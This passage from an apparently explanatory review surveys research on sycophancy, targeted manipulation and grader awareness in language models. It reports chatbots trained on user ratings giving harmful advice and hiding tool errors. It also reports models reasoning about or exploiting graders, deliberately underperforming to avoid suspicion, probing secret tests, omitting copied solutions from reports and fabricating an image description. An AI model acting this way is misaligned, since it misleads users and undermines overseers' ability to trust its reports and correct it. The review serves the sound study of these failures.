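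The model also applied the behavior where it made little sense. In one test, a user asked whether he should take methamphetamine. The notes described him as dependent and as having always opposed the drug, and added that thousands of doctors were certain it would kill him. Only one of 20 answers advised against taking it. Unlike the users in training, who had wanted approval for a habit, he showed no such wish. The answers therefore look more like a fixed response to the description of his character than a prediction of what would please him. However, the notes also described him as taking the chatbot's words as absolute truth, so a model could have predicted that he would be persuaded.

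Changing the notes after training would distinguish these possibilities more clearly. The table shows the answer to expect under each possibility from a model trained on the original descriptions of gullible and independent users.

| New notes about the user | Link to familiar wording | Habit tied to the trait | Prediction of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has twice sent money to strangers who claimed to be his bank | honest advice | encouragement | encouragement |
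| Gullible, but gives top ratings to blunt advice | encouragement | encouragement | honest advice |
| Independent, but gives top ratings to encouragement | honest advice | honest advice | encouragement |

Williams and colleagues don't report testing how a trained model responds to an unfamiliar kind of cue. In their experiments with colors, and in others where they removed the notes, they trained a new model on each kind of cue. The reversed cues in the last two rows would be the most informative test, although a model might not treat the statement about the ratings as true.

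More recent models can tailor a manipulative argument to a person's weakness without training on that person's ratings. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers toward an option the model wouldn't otherwise recommend. Each customer disclosed a difficulty, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or stated the opposite. The researchers counted how often a reply used the disclosure as a reason to choose the promoted option. Across nine open models, an openly worded instruction raised this rate by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones.

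The models' arguments also suited each customer's difficulty. They mostly promised relief to anxious customers, and mostly presented the cost as a saving or an investment to customers short of money. But they did not exploit every weakness. They used fewer such arguments with customers who admitted to knowing little than with knowledgeable ones. One of the newer models, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly ever promoted the option.

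These models got their goal from their instructions, so their behavior doesn't show that training on ratings would produce such a goal. It does make it more plausible that a capable model trained on ratings could work out what a particular user would reward. The eight-billion-parameter model in the earlier experiment may have been doing something much simpler.

### What the model wrote before answering

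Williams and colleagues also asked the model trained with 10% gameable users to reason in writing before answering, which it hadn't done in training. They told it to ask itself repeatedly why it had chosen its goal, because milder instructions had produced only vague claims about helping the user.

The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. For the dependent restaurant owner, it described methamphetamine as the only way to keep his job, and added that agreeing with him would keep him coming back to therapy. For the otherwise identical user with the other notes, it planned to explain the dangers of a relapse. In one answer to the user whom doctors had warned, it reversed the warning, claiming he would die without the drug. Williams and colleagues call this pattern motivated reasoning, because the model justified whatever training had rewarded. In rare cases,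 the reasoning stated an openly harmful purpose, such as exploiting the user's vulnerabilities.

This is only limited evidence of evaluator modeling. The reasoning mentions the traits that distinguish gameable users, and some of it describes them as an opportunity to persuade. But the published examples are about the user's trust and dependence, not ratings or training. Written reasoning also may not reflect what produced the answer. A model with a fixed habit could write a justification that mentions the notes simply because they are in its context.

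### Safeguards that worked only in part

The first safeguard was to mix ordinary safety data into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the models' scores on the public sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the models safer than they were.

The second safeguard was a filter. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried giving GPT-4o-mini a list of principles, having it score harm on a five-point scale, and training the chatbot against the conversations the filter rejected. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was consistently best.

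In the booking conversations, the filter had access to the tool's errors, and its instructions explicitly described hiding an error from the user as deception. The filter stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot began to steer people away from booking instead. When a flight search for a trip to Bali failed, for example, the chatbot reasoned that it could encourage the user to consider other dates or destinations. This also hides the error, in a way that a user is less likely to discover than a false confirmation.

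The filter caught most of the blatant cases in the therapy and politics settings, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that passed. In the booking and advice settings, the filter often missed the subtler steering. Training pressure alone could explain why the chatbot changed tactics, since training reinforced whatever got past the filter and still earned high ratings.

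### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with eight billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win over a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou did not set out to reward harmful answers, and they instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

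GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, each with a short biography, who chose between two versions of each text. In one method, the researchers trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience members had written about the two versions.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's share of choices exceeded 50% when it competed with the original model. The last column gives the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation (in the sales task) or unsupported figures (in the other two tasks).

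| Task | Model | Gain in points | Flagged texts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Five of the six rates rose, but all remained low. The largest increase, which El and Zou correctly describe as 188.6%, was about three percentage points. The number of Llama's sales pitches that were flagged rose from roughly 23 to 27 out of 1,024.

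The abstract also pairs results from different runs. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but misrepresentation rose by only 5.7% in the run with that sales gain. Its election figures combine results from the two models.

The check for unsupported figures is also crude. It flags any number that isn't in the source, so it would catch a post that raised a death toll from 78 to 80, but also one in which the model included a true statistic from its training data. When El and Zou described the audience by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography, sales misrepresentation and populist language still increased on average, but unsupported election figures did not.

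Flagged texts were too rare to account for most of the gains, so training must mainly have improved something else, such as style, with some false claims as a by-product. Hackenburg and colleagues' results on political persuasion suggested much the same.

Text feedback explicitly trains a model to predict its evaluators' thoughts, so it is also a partial test of evaluator modeling, though El and Zou don't present it as one. It won slightly more approval on average than imitation alone. Across two models and five kinds of harmful content, it produced a higher rate than imitation alone in six of ten comparisons, a lower rate in three, and the same rate in one. Learning to predict the audience didn't consistently make the texts more misleading. However, the model may not have used those predictions when it wrote, and it never learned which audience members would read a given text.

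### How far simulated users stand in for people

The gameable users in Williams and colleagues' experiments rewarded harmful advice because the researchers had prompted them to. The experiments therefore show what training does if such users exist, but they don't measure how common such users are. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter even if only a small minority of users are gameable. The 2% experiment supports this, provided that something in the conversation reveals which users are gameable.

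Using Llama as both chatbot and user may also have made the ratings easier to exploit. Kirchner and colleagues raised a similar concern about a prover and verifier of the same size. The Gemma results make this less worrying, because the Gemma chatbots were a different model from the simulated users.

El and Zou's audience is odder, with biographies that include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The researchers checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is very close to the simulated result. But the choices came from 38 people, each of whom judged about 25 products, and the significance test treats every choice as independent, which overstates the certainty. The comparison also covered only 49 products. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, about one of the trained model's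 descriptions would have been misleading, so the test shows that people liked the new style but gives almost no evidence on whether they reward false claims.

People sometimes approve of an adviser that works against them. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised people while following a hidden objective. The odds that a person chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. Training a model on such ratings could reinforce manipulation. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 offers some evidence from a deployed chatbot.

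Targeting is less of a danger when paid annotators supply the feedback. As Williams and colleagues point out, the model usually has no information about the individual annotator, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators tend to share. But when annotators hold the conversations themselves, their messages may reveal what they are likely to reward.

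## Flattery in preference data and deployed chatbots

Experiments with simulated users can't show how strongly real people reward flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic studied this using comparisons that people had already made between chatbot replies. The chatbots in the study are long obsolete, but people's preferences have presumably changed less.

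### What people's comparisons reward

Sharma and colleagues sampled 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset of comparisons in which annotators judged replies to their own messages. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the beliefs of the person who asked. The researchers then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the annotators' choices when the other features were equal.

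The regression predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone predicted choices better. No single feature shifted the probability of a choice more than about six percentage points from 50%. People also tended to choose the more truthful reply.

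Strong optimization can magnify even a preference this small. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, a 56% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24 points. If a model agreed with users 30% of the time before training, the gap would raise that rate to 35% at β = 1 and to 59% at β = 5. But this assumes that agreeing and disagreeing replies are otherwise alike. When the user is wrong, an agreeing reply is rewarded for matching the user's belief but penalized for being untrue, so it could score higher or lower than a disagreeing reply.

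### Convincing errors against corrections

To set the two preferences against each other, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each, they prepared a bare correction ("I don't think that's right"), a correction with an explanation, and a paragraph defending the misconception. To produce the defense, a language model instructed to deceive people subtly wrote 4,096 versions, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

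The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot of the time, preferred the defense to the bare correction 95% of the time. That is a contest between a polished paragraph and a single sentence, so the result may owe as much to effort as to agreement. The reward model usually preferred the explained correction to the defense. On the hardest of eight levels of difficulty, however, it chose the defense 45% of the time. (The researchers rated a misconception as harder if Claude 2 gave it a higher probability of being true.)

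Crowdworkers then made 1,330 choices between the defenses and the explained corrections, without looking anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. The workers were judging someone else's exchange, which should have made them more impartial than the person who held the belief.

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to praise a text the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N sampling, which picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses from an older model, made responses less likely to repeat such mistakes or adopt a wrong answer the user suggested. This could be because the reward model scores agreement higher on some prompts and correction higher on others, as Shapira and colleagues later found in public reward models.

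Even where optimization reduced sycophancy, the reward model left much of it in place. In another test, the researchers drew 4,096 replies to each misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic. A judge that always picked a truthful reply when one existed would have returned a sycophantic reply for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, while the Claude 2 reward model returned one for about 75%. For roughly half of these misconceptions, then, the reward model ranked a sycophantic reply above an available truthful one.

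If human raters are the source of the bias, a reward model that never learned from them might lack it. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) offers slight support for this. Training against Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI-generated comparisons, barely increased sycophantic feedback on poems. But the language model that generated those comparisons also tended toward sycophancy, so the absence of human raters does not fully explain the small increase.

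### Sycophancy before preference training

Sharma and colleagues also found that their models were already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Some later studies traced the behavior to the original training on text, and others to the stages that turn a model into an assistant. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies disagreed partly because researchers measured sycophancy by counting changed answers.

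A chatbot can look less deferential than its base model just because it is more confident in its original answer. A model changes its answer only if a user's claim outweighs the original answer's lead. Suppose a claim cuts the right answer's lead by two points of log-odds in both a base model and the chatbot made from it. If the lead was one point in the base model and three in the chatbot, only the base model switches, although the claim influenced both equally.

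Yao and colleagues measured the lead and the influence separately in 13 versions of open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They covered the stages from base model to finished chatbot, and found two behaviors with different origins:

- Deference to a claim in the question was present in every base model. A claim from a professor moved the base models more than one from an unreliable source, and the chatbots ranked sources in the same order.
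- Giving way to an objection mostly appeared later. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers. Every version with further training abandoned right answers more often than its base model did, at every level of confidence.

Some of those versions had only imitated example answers and had not yet learned from any comparisons, so a model can start giving way without preference training. The examples themselves may have taught the habit, since a polite assistant in a sample conversation often apologizes when a user objects. The comparison with base models also needs caution. A model that has never learned to hold a conversation may repeat its answer simply because it is continuing the text before it.

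Both findings weaken the claim that human approval creates sycophancy from nothing, but approval could still amplify it, as Shapira and colleagues' formula describes.

### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels and personal decisions, which often lack the clear right answers that factual questions have. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how people respond when a chatbot affirms what they did.

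In two experiments, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticized that person's actions. In the third experiment, 800 people talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict of their own. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

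The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the chatbot took the participant's side.

| Rating | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
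| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the supportive chatbot more. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received support apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. In the second experiment, half of the participants were told that a human had written the reply. They rated it higher, but it didn't change their views of the dispute any more than a reply labeled as AI did.

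Participants apparently did not see the support as flattery. According to the preprint, they described the two chatbots as objective or fair about equally often. A rater who mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion will reward it even when trying to reward honesty.

The design's main weakness was that it had no neutral reply. The alternative to flattery was a chatbot instructed to treat the person's actions as morally unacceptable, and people may have rated it lower because it was harsh. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition was hard to construct because readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Still, a developer who wants an honest chatbot would train it to disagree tactfully, and the gap in ratings between flattery and tactful disagreement could be much smaller than the one in the table. The researchers also did not train a model on these ratings, so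 the experiments show an incentive to flatter but not whether training on the ratings would make a model more flattering.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on such ratings. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

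OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

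Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A calculation with invented numbers shows how such changes can together favor flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores one point more than a flattering one on the main signal, and two points less on user ratings. If a change moves a fifth of the total weight from the main signal to user ratings, the honest reply still leads by 0.4 points. A second change of the same size puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.2 points. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

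The checks before release gave conflicting results:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behavior felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

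OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn.

By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation), expecting this to reduce much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release.

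The episode shows that a chatbot can become noticeably more sycophantic while its users' ratings look good, and that a large developer's checks can miss the change. It can't establish that the thumbs-up reward was the cause, because OpenAI made several changes at once and reversed them all together. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and no outsider could check it. To isolate the cause, the company would have to train the same model again without the new reward and compare the two. It may have done so, but neither account mentions such a comparison.

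### Users and paid annotators

Feedback from users is likely to reward flattery more than feedback from paid annotators does. A developer can tell annotators to put accuracy first, give them time to check facts, and dismiss careless ones. Users can rate a reply for any reason. They also have a personal stake in the answer and often hold the belief that an honest reply would correct. Shapira and colleagues base their conjecture about people who rate replies to their own prompts on this last point.

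The timing of users' ratings can also distort the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot partly to earn "love" reactions. Users tended to give these at the end of a conversation, and the chatbot learned to end conversations. It asked about half as many follow-up questions and repeatedly answered gibberish with "Bye!". This isn't flattery, but it shows that training can exploit raters' habits.

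Some developers use these signals sparingly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of 15 successive versions of a social chatbot built on Llama 3.1, describes models that predicted five kinds of user reaction. The developers ended up using only two of these predictions, the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance that the user would continue within ten minutes. They used them to select examples for the chatbot to imitate, and wrote that how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning remains an open question.

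There is less direct evidence that users and annotators differ than these reasons suggest. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers, who judged other people's exchanges, usually preferred the truth, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to the chatbot that took their side. But the studies also differed in subject, since the first was about facts and the second about quarrels. Within Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot's support raised its quality ratings less when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's. One would expect the opposite if a personal stake were the main reason people reward flattery, though a live conversation differs from a written scenario in many other ways.

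Paid annotators and users can overlap. The hh-rlhf annotators were paid, but they were also the users in the conversations they judged. Whether raters are paid probably matters less than whether they wrote the prompt, hold the belief in question, or can check it.

### Whether chatbots are becoming less sycophantic

Recent studies report high rates of sycophancy, but they don't show a trend. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 chatbots between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several open models. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time. The chatbots' rate was 48% higher, which means 48 percentage points, judging by the paper's chart. The chatbots also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set involving deception, illegality or other harm. These rates exclude replies that were neutral or approved only by implication.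 For a typical chatbot, that left 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice.

When Reddit users had judged a person to be in the wrong, the chatbots took that person's side 51% of the time. This isn't necessarily flattery, because the researchers had chosen only cases with that verdict, and a chatbot that was lenient toward everybody would have produced the same result. A better test is to present the same conflict from both sides. According to *When the market asks no price*, which summarizes results from the ELEPHANT benchmark, language models affirmed both parties to a moral conflict in 48% of cases, apparently siding with whoever was asking.

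Sycophancy on factual questions varies even more. Yao and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots dropped correct answers to between 10% and 80% of questions after an objection, depending on the model and the wording. Their own tests used models from 2024. Neither their study nor that of Cheng and colleagues repeats the same measurement on successive generations of one company's chatbot, which would be necessary to show that the rate has fallen since the GPT-4o episode. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026.

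A single rate could also hide opposite trends. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that further training can make a model hold its first answer more firmly but abandon it more readily when a user objects. A benchmark that includes the user's opinion in the question might then show an improvement, while one in which the user objects afterward shows a decline. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways in which researchers have defined and measured sycophancy, and add that researchers have not tested whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

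Different kinds of sycophancy may also arise from different mechanisms within a model. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but the models' internal activations separated the three kinds perfectly from the 14th layer onward. If these are separate mechanisms, a developer could suppress one and leave the others intact.

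### What a flattering model has to represent

A model that sides with whichever party to a quarrel is asking must represent which party that is but, like any sycophantic model, it need not represent what earns a good rating. Yao and colleagues found that base models gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source before being rewarded for pleasing people. The models could have learned this from ordinary text, in which professors are more often right.

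Giving way to objections looks even more like a habit. When the objection named another answer, most of the trained models gave up high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones. A model weighing the objection as evidence should have given up its high-confidence answers less often. These models seem to have learned to concede when challenged, which they could do without representing what earns a good rating.

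The GPT-4o update is harder to classify because its users were also its evaluators. As in Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model may only have learned to respond to cues, or it may have learned to predict what each user would rate highly, particularly with the help of memory. OpenAI saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did.

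## What models' reasoning and activations show about their graders

Researchers can look for a representation of the grader in the reasoning many recent models write before they answer and in a model's internal activations. Most of the evidence so far comes from coding and other computer tasks with automatic graders, not from training on human feedback.

### Metagaming in o3's written reasoning

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how the written reasoning of OpenAI's 2025 model o3 changed during training. They compared checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from different points in a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities, before it had any safety training.

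The term metagaming comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use it for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task as presented. In one of their tests, the model keeps a log of measurements that exceed a required limit, and its instructions push it toward a goal that honest entries would hurt. Reasoning about how a supervisor in the story will react isn't metagaming, because the supervisor is part of the task. A late checkpoint's reasoning did include metagaming, in the form of speculation that the scoring might use a language model to judge whether the answer was believable.

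Under this definition, a model can metagame even if it is wrong about the grader or hasn't settled whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. It can also metagame and behave well. In another test, the model had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered running code anyway, decided that someone inspecting the conversation would see it, and complied. Nothing in that reasoning suggests that it would comply if it thought nobody could check.

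To count metagaming, the researchers had another language model flag it in the transcripts. They also used separate measures for each test, such as whether the model discussed hidden oversight or what the environment might reward. Both approaches depend on interpreting the model's very odd wording. As training went on, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the story, and the researchers spotted these terms only through extensive manual review. The model also wrote "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research organization, more often than "OpenAI", apparently as a label for almost anything related to evaluation or deception.

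### How the reasoning changed during training

Metagaming became more common in tests of both capability and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). A narrower measure, how often the model wrote that it was in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests. The model therefore hadn't started to call everything an alignment test. OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tests at that stage.

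Training seems to have made the model more inclined to reason about evaluation without making it much better at recognizing tests. In the log test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. When the researchers asked the model afterward whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period.

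The most informative comparison uses a question-answering test in which the model learns that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold will prevent its deployment, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. In the control version, scoring below the threshold prevents deployment. Reasoning about evaluation increased during training only in the first version. Both versions gave the model the same evidence that it was being tested, so the increase must have depended on the incentive.

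However, more reasoning about graders did not generally mean worse behavior. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its private survey answers, it considered more and more kinds of oversight and possible rules for reward, but its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended near where it had started. Successful reward hacking in the training tasks also remained very rare.

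Later training, including safety training, did not eliminate metagaming. On a coding task that is impossible to complete, where the model might claim success anyway, metagaming fell only from 62.1% at a late checkpoint to 58.3% in the released model. On the question-answering test, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya have not yet been able to tell whether the model learned to keep honest logs because it should, or is still tracking the grader without writing about it.

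### From reasoning to action

Højmark and colleagues tested two o3 checkpoints on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. In one task, the user asks for an odd number, but the prompt also contains data showing that a grader rewards even numbers. A late checkpoint explicitly disregarded the request to satisfy the grader. (The researchers acknowledge that they picked their examples for effect.)

Across the tasks, the checkpoints wrote about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without any written reasoning about a grader. Both checkpoints also searched for the grader or read its code in up to a third of the samples on these tasks. The rates are high partly because the researchers had put a grader within reach, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would look for one in ordinary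 work.

Later models from two companies have also taken actions that are hard to explain without some representation of a checker. Højmark and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite a test by the AI evaluation organization METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. A model that had only learned to write answers that score well would not normally make an answer worse or use submissions to find out what the tests contain.

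Written metagaming appears to be rare in everyday use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a sample of public traffic. The two rates aren't comparable because the samples involved different models. The counts include only written reasoning that an automatic filter flagged for manual review, so they can't rule out unwritten metagaming. But they show that the rates of 50% or more on alignment tests come from unusual situations that readily prompt a model to think about oversight.

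### Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes similar reasoning early in training, mostly in tasks that involved operating ordinary software on a computer. The prompts in these cases did not mention grading, though there were hints of it, such as a computer with only one usable application or very detailed instructions.

In one example, the model had to add a post to a shop's scheduling tool. It wrote a list of what "the grader probably checks", including a discount code, a link and the absence of hashtags. The list seems to match what the user wanted, so satisfying this imagined grader would also have satisfied the user.

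In another example, satisfying the grader differed from helping the user. The user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model suggested that the grader's computer clock might be set to an earlier date, and considered how to satisfy such a grader. It did not ask the user which date they meant, as a human assistant who cared about the result presumably would have.

Anthropic found no clear examples of such open reasoning in the final model, which also made fewer misleading claims of success than earlier models. Anthropic still considered the trend concerning because the early versions seemed to prioritize appearing to succeed over actually succeeding.

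A separate review covered 780 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. In one, a version of the model without the usual safety training faced a task with two conflicting requirements. It favored the one that was easier to check, reasoning that the grader would certainly penalize errors there but probably couldn't verify the other. This closely resembles the lease example, where Response B passed the quick check and would have failed only a longer one. The case comes from a single transcript, and the grader was presumably automatic, but it shows that a model can work out this strategy explicitly.

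### Signs of unwritten grader awareness

Anthropic also looked for representations of graders that never appeared in the model's writing. It used a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's activations into short English descriptions. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes (complete attempts at a task) from the reinforcement learning of Opus 4.8. They translated the activations at 50 random points in each episode, and a classifier based on Claude judged whether any description reflected reasoning about a grader.

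In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions mentioned a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's output had. A second classifier flagged episodes in which the model seemed to be adapting its behavior to exploit the grader. These made up 0.5% of all episodes, but they include some in which the prompt did mention grading, and Anthropic considers many of them fairly harmless.

The 5% figure could be too low or too high. Fifty points are a small fraction of a long episode, so the method may have missed a lot. But each point is also a chance for a false alarm. If the tools wrongly reported a grader at one point in a thousand, these errors were independent, and a single report were enough to flag an episode, they would flag 4.9% of episodes in which the model never represented a grader. Anthropic has some evidence from other experiments that the descriptions aren't just invented, but doesn't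 trust the method to give precise rates. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that most of the automated evaluators in the report come from the same family of models. If they share the same assumptions, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Even a correct description of a model's activations doesn't show that the model acted on what they represent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, makes this point about its own examples. In one, Mythos 5 refuses to continue a harmful text. The translated activations contain repeated references to a possible test, but Anthropic can't determine whether this suspicion contributed to the refusal.

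In another example, a coding agent finds a finished solution to its task in the project's version history, which it isn't forbidden to consult. In its written reasoning, the model recognizes that the task is graded. It copies from the solution but presents this choice as good engineering, and its final report doesn't mention the solution. At the point where the model justifies the choice, the translation of its activations describes reasoning that has to look like good practice and not just like matching the grader. If that translation is accurate, the model represented the difference between its stated justification and its actual reason.

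A third case bears more directly on misleading answers because no grader is involved. A user asked Mythos 5 about an image, but the conversation contained only a placeholder. The model described the image in detail anyway, and translations of its activations repeatedly described the answer as fabricated. Wen and colleagues' probe found no comparable sign in a model that wrote faulty programs, perhaps because that model couldn't solve the problems. Here, the missing image was obvious from the conversation. But this also weakens the evidence, since information about the placeholder in the activations might be enough for a translation tool to describe the answer as fabricated.

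### What a probe can show, and what steering adds

Activations are long lists of numbers, and a probe is usually a weighted sum of them. Researchers might choose weights that make the sum high in training environments with weak tests and low in those with strong tests.

A probe's results can be misleading even if it works on new examples. If environments with weak tests also have shorter instructions, for example, the probe may be detecting instruction length rather than weak tests. The model may also not use the information the probe detects, since predicting text well requires keeping track of many details that are irrelevant to any particular decision.

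Steering can show whether the model uses the information. Suppose the activations at some point extend 3 units along the direction for "a grader will check this". Researchers can subtract those 3 units and let the model continue. If the output changes in a way that other activation changes of the same size don't produce, something along that direction was influencing the output.

Anthropic applied both methods to Claude Fable 5. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, probes showed that the model represented more exploitable training environments differently from less exploitable ones. This difference grew during training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. When researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. The lower reward means that the representation had been helping the model score well.

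Digital Applied (2026), an outside summary of the report, puts hidden grader awareness at about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking, and active exploitation at 6% of episodes. These figures don't show that the newer model has higher grader awareness than Opus 4.8, because the 5% reported for Opus 4.8 is an average over all kinds of training. Anthropic also reports that grader awareness was lower in deployment settings.

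A fall in reward doesn't show whether the model had been cheating. A programmer who knows which requirements the tests cover will probably pass more of them, and can do so by writing better code. Without that knowledge, the programmer would score lower even if every earlier answer had been honest. Anthropic found that steering against grader awareness affected how the model communicated in coding tasks, which suggests that the representation influences presentation as well as code. To connect this to misleading answers, researchers would have to check whether the steered model's messages are more accurate, or easier for people to judge correctly.

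### When awareness of evaluation makes a model more honest

In a related experiment on Opus 4.8, Anthropic suppressed activation directions associated with awareness of being evaluated, then ran the model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behavior. Important omissions and failures to disclose bad behavior became more common. In the scenarios that got worse, the model often identified a problem in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer or went ahead regardless. These results aren't what one would expect from a scheming model. Anthropic tentatively concluded that awareness of evaluation makes the model slightly more honest, forthright and thorough.

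A model's representation of its evaluator can therefore reduce misleading answers as well as cause them, depending on what the model represents the evaluator as wanting and being able to check. If it represents the evaluator as looking for omissions, that can lead it to disclose them. This is worrying because some of the honesty may depend on that representation, and could weaken when the model doesn't predict that anyone will check.

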